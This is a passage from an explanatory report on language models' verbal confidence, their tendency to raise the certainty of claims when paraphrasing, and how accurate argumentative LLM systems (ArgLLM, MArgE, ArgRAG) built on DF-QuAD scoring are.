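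Very small models are even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Many experiments with argumentative language models have used models about this size.

### From "may" to "is"

Words such as "unlikely" add a further difficulty, because readers have to interpret them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the numbers that models attach to such words with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words much as people do but gave them somewhat higher probabilities, especially "possible". People's interpretations vary widely, so a particular reader may understand a word differently even if the model matches the human average.

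Models may also use these words inconsistently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists average probabilities for phrases in the answers of some older models. For GPT-4o on science questions, "I think" averaged 0.71 and "very likely" only 0.36. For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, "likely" averaged 0.997 and "highly likely" 0.008. Such extreme values may come from only a few answers, but a reader who took the phrases literally would have ranked these answers wrongly. One remedy is to choose the phrase to match a number, as *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does using average human interpretations of 35 expressions.

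Certainty can also change when a model rewrites someone else's text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reword scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. In one case, a report listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for an abnormality, but the paraphrase stated it as the cause.

| Task | Share of outputs with changed certainty |
|---|---|
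| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 38–64% |
| Rewrite a finding as news | 44–75% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24–38% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 13–27% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a sentence as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse in the medical texts, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. Asking the models to preserve certainty helped but did not solve the problem. Belem and colleagues cite an estimate that the media also inflate about 30 per cent of the scientific findings they report.

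These percentages depend on the judgement of another model, GPT-5.4-mini. Its judgements matched the consensus of 129 human readers more closely than the average reader's did, but the readers agreed only weakly with one another about which of two texts was more certain. Belem and colleagues also cite studies in which more confident wording changed readers' beliefs more and led them to rely too heavily on a model.

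When a language model writes an argument for an argument system, it could change "weight loss may be a sign of cancer" to "weight loss is a sign of cancer". The score would then apply to a stronger statement than the medical evidence supports.

### How an argumentative language model works

Gabriel Freedman and colleagues at Imperial College London introduced argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs, in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. The program checks a claim in four steps:

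1. It asks a language model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. A deeper version also asks for a supporter and an attacker of each of these.
2. It asks the model how likely each argument is to be valid, from 0 to 100 per cent.
3. It combines these scores with the claim's starting score by the DF-QuAD formulas. The starting score is either 0.5 or the model's own confidence in the claim.
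4. It accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

In one example, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument, that the works were controversial, scores 0.85, and the attacking argument, that precise historical records are lacking, scores 0.70. The formula would raise the claim's score from a starting value of 0.5 to 0.575. The published result is 0.75, which implies a starting score of about 0.71. Most of the final score would then come from the model's own starting score for the claim, and the two arguments would add only about 0.04.

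The request for a score combines two questions, whether the argument is true and how well it supports or attacks the claim. A score of 0.7 could mean that the argument is doubtful but would be decisive if true, or that it is certainly true but barely relevant. Some of MYCIN's certainty factors had the same ambiguity. Han and colleagues asked the two questions separately in their 2026 system for judging debates, and its accuracy was 78.4 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent when they asked for a single score. The ArgLLM request also includes an instruction to be well calibrated, but arguments, unlike claims, have no recorded outcomes to compare the scores with.

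A user can contest the verdict by changing the arguments or their scores. In a published example, the program rejected a true claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. The user noticed a fallacy in that argument and lowered its score to 0.5, and the program then accepted the claim. In the web version, which Dejl and colleagues describe, users can also upload documents for the model to draw on or type new information into a chat. The program can turn that information into further arguments.

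This improves on a bare answer because the user can see exactly what a correction will change. But the program does not check the user's corrections, so a mistaken user can overturn a correct verdict just as easily. In 2026 the Imperial College researchers still left it to future work to test whether the explanations help people make decisions.

### How much the arguments contribute

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to score the arguments. The comparison used three small models and three datasets, each with 250 true and 250 false claims. TruthfulClaim tests common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical examinations. Combining the models and datasets with one or two layers of arguments and two ways to set the claim's starting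 score gave 36 configurations.

Asking the model directly for a score gave the most accurate verdicts in 25 configurations and was never significantly worse than the best method. The other three methods had the model write ten versions of a text and measured how much they differed. This measure is questionable for arguments, since a model might be able to write several different good arguments for the same claim. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and they had to convert the other methods' results to a scale from 0 to 1, which probably put those methods at a disadvantage.

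The claim's starting score often mattered more than how the arguments were scored. The table shows the results with one argument for the claim and one against, using scores written in the model's output.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, claim starts at 0.5 | Accuracy, model scores claim | Brier score, claim starts at 0.5 | Brier score, model scores claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, TruthfulClaim | 0.626 | 0.664 | 0.217 | 0.253 |
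| Llama 3.1, StrategyClaim | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.239 | 0.324 |
| Llama 3.1, MedClaim | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.243 | 0.274 |
| Gemma 2, TruthfulClaim | 0.682 | 0.732 | 0.234 | 0.209 |
| Gemma 2, StrategyClaim | 0.656 | 0.708 | 0.239 | 0.240 |
| Gemma 2, MedClaim | 0.596 | 0.578 | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TruthfulClaim | 0.748 | 0.816 | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o-mini, StrategyClaim | 0.646 | 0.742 | 0.204 | 0.197 |
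| GPT-4o-mini, MedClaim | 0.638 | 0.718 | 0.220 | 0.187 |

Letting the model score the claim raised accuracy in eight of the nine rows, for example from 0.748 to 0.816 for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulClaim. Accuracy without this score was still above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the arguments contain some information, but the score adds information about the claim that they do not capture.

The original ArgLLM experiments also tested the model's stated confidence in the claim without any arguments. Across the 22 combinations of model and dataset, adding one argument for the claim and one against it to this confidence score raised accuracy by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. Removing the confidence score and keeping the arguments lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. GPT-4o, the strongest model in those experiments, reached 82 per cent on MedClaim with its stated confidence alone, 83 per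 cent with arguments added, and 74 per cent with arguments and a neutral starting score. When asked directly whether each claim was true, it was right 85 per cent of the time.

One likely reason is that the same model writes the arguments and scores both them and the claim. If it gives a false claim a high score, it will probably also score the argument for that claim too high. DF-QuAD then treats these scores as separate contributions, so it can count the same error twice.

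Judging by the Brier scores, this can do harm. Giving every claim a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. When the model scored the claim, four of the nine results were worse than that, all from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Llama's accuracy on StrategyClaim hardly changed, but its Brier score rose from 0.239 to 0.324, so its verdicts had become more confident. GPT-4o-mini improved on both measures, so the effect depends on how reliable the model's own confidence is.

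### Merging arguments from several models

Using different models to write and to score the arguments might make the contributions more independent. In MArgE, by Ng and colleagues, three small models each write up to three arguments about a claim. The program merges these arguments into one tree, and GPT-4o-mini scores each one. The table shows the accuracy with one layer of arguments.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
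|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini without arguments | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Majority vote of three ArgLLMs, GPT-4o-mini scores claim | 82.3% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o-mini scores claim | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |

Merging the arguments into one tree worked better than taking a vote among three separate ArgLLMs, but scoring the claim itself again gave the largest gain, raising accuracy by an average of 13.3 points. The full system did better than GPT-4o-mini alone on TruthfulClaim, about equally well on StrategyClaim and worse on MedClaim. A second layer of arguments raised its accuracy on MedClaim to 73.3 per cent, still below the 76 per cent that GPT-4o-mini reached alone. The small models' medical arguments seem to have led the system to wrong answers.

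Three models trained on similar text may produce the same argument three times, and DF-QuAD would count every copy, as MYCIN's formula did with repeated news reports. MArgE can prevent this by merging arguments with similar meanings, but merging lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Counting duplicates could still be harmful, because it can inflate a claim's score without changing the verdict, and so without affecting accuracy.

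GPT-4o-mini chooses from a list of verbal labels, which the program converts to fixed numbers. "Uncertain" becomes 0.5 for a claim but 0.05 for an argument. Ng and colleagues chose these numbers in advance, whereas Judson and colleagues could compare Derek's labels with laboratory results.

### Tests in 2026

More capable models have not made the basic method competitive. Han and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the debate experiments described earlier, where ArgLLM did about ten points worse than asking the model directly. They also tested ArgRAG, which checks claims by arranging retrieved passages into a graph of attacks and supports. With ten passages per claim, ArgRAG was right 68.7, 62.3 and 79.5 per cent of the time on three datasets, compared with 78.2, 78.0 and 83.0 per cent for the model when it was given the passages directly. Letting a model set ArgRAG's starting scores helped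 only slightly.

Argument structure was more useful when given to the model as extra information. Accuracy on the first of these datasets rose to 80.3 per cent when the model received all the passages, a credibility score for each, and a list of the passages that survived the attacks. On the other two datasets, using this method for every claim gave slightly worse results than giving the model the passages alone.

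Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, trained a scoring model so that the verdicts DF-QuAD calculated from its scores would match known answers as closely as possible. Their system starts every claim at 0.5 and labels it "uncertain" if its final strength is between one third and two thirds. On 750 claims, the small model Qwen3-8B was right 63.5 per cent of the time when asked directly and 58.5 per cent with arguments it had scored itself. With the trained scorer, accuracy rose to 67.7 per cent, slightly above the 65.9 per cent of a model trained to give the verdict directly. On a second dataset, the directly trained model did slightly better.

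Freedman and colleagues also checked the argument scores themselves. When they reworded an argument without changing its meaning, the untrained model's scores typically varied by about 0.1. Training made the scores more consistent, but it did not always improve how well they ranked arguments by quality. The scorer with the most accurate verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the untrained model. Another trained scorer reached 0.94, but only 59 per cent of its verdicts were right. The reference ranking is not an objective standard, because GPT-5 had written the arguments in order of quality, but scores can evidently lead to correct verdicts without being good measures of the arguments.

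### Easier to inspect

On this evidence, argument structure makes a model's confidence easier to inspect but not more meaningful. A known formula produces the final number from the displayed scores, whereas no such formula connects a model's answer to a written explanation added to it. But the model still supplies the scores itself, and the tree does not show why one argument has 0.85 and another 0.70.

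The most accurate versions give the least complete explanations. Suppose the model gives a claim a starting score of 0.9, its supporter 0.3 and its attacker 0.7. DF-QuAD lowers the claim's score to 0.54, and the program accepts the claim even though the attacker is much stronger than the supporter. The claim is accepted because it started at 0.9, and no argument in the tree justifies that score. Starting every claim at 0.5 removes this unexplained influence, but it made the verdicts less accurate in most of the experiments.

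Accuracy tests without users also don't measure the main potential benefit, that someone with relevant knowledge can find a bad argument and remove it. Derek's expert reviewers did this successfully in a few difficult cases. The arguments may therefore be the most useful part of the display for a doctor using an ArgLLM, because the doctor can check them against the patient's record. Checking the scores requires the outcomes of many similar cases.
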